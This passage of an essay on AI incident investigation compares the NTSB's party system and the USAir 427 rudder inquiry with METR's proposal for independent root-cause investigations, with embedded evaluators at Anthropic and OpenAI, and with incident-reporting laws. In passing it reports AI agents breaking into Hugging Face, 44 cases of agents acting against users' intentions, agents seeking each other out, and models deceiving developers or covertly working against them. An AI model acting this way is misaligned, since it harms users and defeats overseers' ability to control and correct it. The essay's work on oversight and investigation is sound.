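US law also forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, from releasing cockpit recordings, though it publishes written transcripts. This protection has become harder to maintain. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that the board had published images of the sound frequencies from a UPS crash in Louisville, and that people used AI tools to turn them back into audio, which took one man about ten minutes. The board took its public files on thousands of investigations offline while it looked for similar images.

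Protection that makes sense for a company's staff doesn't automatically make sense for the company, though. A pilot may lose her livelihood for telling the truth, and if she keeps quiet, nobody may ever know. A large company has lawyers, keeps the records, and can profit from a mistaken explanation.

### How aviation divides the work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. The investigating authority must be independent, and its sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Before publishing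 its report, it sends a draft to the participating countries, which can ask it to attach their disagreements.

Under its "party system", the NTSB in the United States invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join the groups that gather facts. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. After the January 2025 midair collision in Washington, for example, American Airlines said that its regional carrier PSA was cooperating as a party (Skores, 2025, *US Army and FAA in the hot seat publicly*). Parties can propose findings to the board, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

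The board can also discipline a party. In 2024, Boeing briefed reporters without permission on the investigation into a door plug that had blown out of a 737. In response, the board stopped sharing information from the investigation with Boeing, which still had to answer the board's questions.

Critics have long pointed out that parties expect to be sued and so have a stake in what the evidence shows. RAND made this complaint in a 1999 study that the board had commissioned. At that time, the most recent test of the system had been the investigation into the loss of USAir Flight 427.

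### USAir Flight 427

On 8 September 1994, a Boeing 737 was approaching Pittsburgh when it flew into the turbulent wake of an airliner ahead. It rolled left, and less than half a minute later it hit the ground, killing all 132 people on board. The evidence suggested that the rudder had swung fully left and stayed there, but the flight recorder did not record the positions of the rudder or the pedals that controlled it.

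Boeing told the board that there was no proof of a malfunction, and that a pilot startled by the wake could plausibly have pressed and held the left pedal. Audi had offered much the same explanation for its cars, and Boeing's deserved consideration for the same reason. The rival explanation was that the rudder had moved by itself, or even in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

Investigators suspected a valve in the unit that powered the rudder. The valve's housing held two metal cylinders, called slides, one inside the other, which directed hydraulic fluid to push the rudder left or right. Investigators recovered the unit from the wreckage, and at first it passed its tests. In 1996, they chilled it to far below freezing and pumped hot fluid into it so that the slides would expand faster than the housing. The outer slide jammed. A new unit did not jam in the same test.

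Boeing's engineers then studied the measurements and noticed that, with the outer slide stuck, the inner one could travel too far and send fluid the wrong way. A pilot who pressed the right pedal would get left rudder, and pressing harder would not help.

The test used temperatures more extreme than investigators would expect in flight, so it showed that the valve could reverse, but not that it had done so. The board needed evidence from the flight itself. Its simulations of a reversal matched the recorded motion of the aircraft. The first officer's grunts on the cockpit recording suggested that he was straining against a pedal that would not move. That fits a jam much better than it fits him pressing the wrong pedal, which would have gone down easily. In June 1996, the crew of another 737, Eastwind Flight 517, had survived an uncommanded roll and could describe it. In March 1999, the board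 concluded that a reversal was the most likely cause.

In 1997, before the investigation of Flight 427 had ended, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a redesigned valve. This was sensible because a valve that could reverse needed replacing whether or not it had caused the crash.

Boeing's engineers found the best evidence against Boeing's preferred explanation, and the board would have struggled to find it without them. If Boeing had written the report, it might have blamed a startled pilot. I think this is the best argument for the party system, though the system depended on the engineers reporting what they saw.

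### METR's proposal for AI incidents

No equivalent system exists for AI. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in, METR set out how independent researchers might investigate such events. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In a report that May, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions.

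The investigators would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the causes in training and assess whether the company's planned fixes would address them. To do this, they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

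METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could test OpenAI's theory that its agents learned from team tasks to seek each other out. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and proposes a narrower one to establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI that summer was the narrower kind.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made a broader promise: to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for them. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but the trouble at Hugging Face began much earlier in development.

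Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

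According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares hosting independent evaluators to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower.

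| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Cannot see the models' design |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers that run only |
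| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to freely |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and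 that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. This rule is defensible, since staff can be wrong and office gossip isn't evidence. But employees' remarks often help an investigator decide where to look, and a company that approves the witnesses and confirms their statements has considerable control over what is published. Staff may also be cautious because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, apparently over sharing information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and he now calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

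Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its own limits publicly as essential to the deal. This right is valuable because readers can allow for a gap they know about. Most of Second Sight's readers did not know about the gaps in its work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company being examined can set different terms for each investigator. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) By that standard, METR's work at Anthropic isn't independent either, and I doubt any voluntary arrangement could be. It still seems useful to distinguish evaluators who can publish over the company's objection from those who can't.

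An evaluator's financial ties to the laboratory are another worry. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to stay on good terms.

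thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. None of them is an incident investigation either. An assessor who already knows the systems could start one faster and more cheaply, which would lower C and raise d, but only if the company let them.

### Duties to report and powers to investigate

Most new AI laws in the United States require companies to report that an incident happened. A power to investigate goes further by letting someone else demand the evidence and test the company's explanation.

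California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report is the developer's own account and must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short, plain statement of what happened. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

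The definition in SB 53 is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". This overlooks California's law but may be close to the truth in practice. He supports two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the newspaper describes as proposals for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

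Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems until at least December 2027. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that Article 73 covers what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to conduct the investigation it requires. The article does include one very good rule, which is that providers must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

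Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents from them, evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It's less clear how far these investigative powers extend to unreleased models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

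American authorities can compel evidence too, using older laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

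These inquiries may turn up documents that no invited evaluator would see. But they aim to establish whether someone broke the law, so a company's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. Annex 13 avoids this problem by keeping blame out of the investigation. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, say that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They want Congress to create such an agency, modelled on the NTSB. It would investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, and would protect some confidential information. It could compel documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

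Staffing an AI agency would be difficult. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The NTSB copes with a similar shortage by borrowing engineers from manufacturers, and an AI agency would probably have to borrow them from developers.
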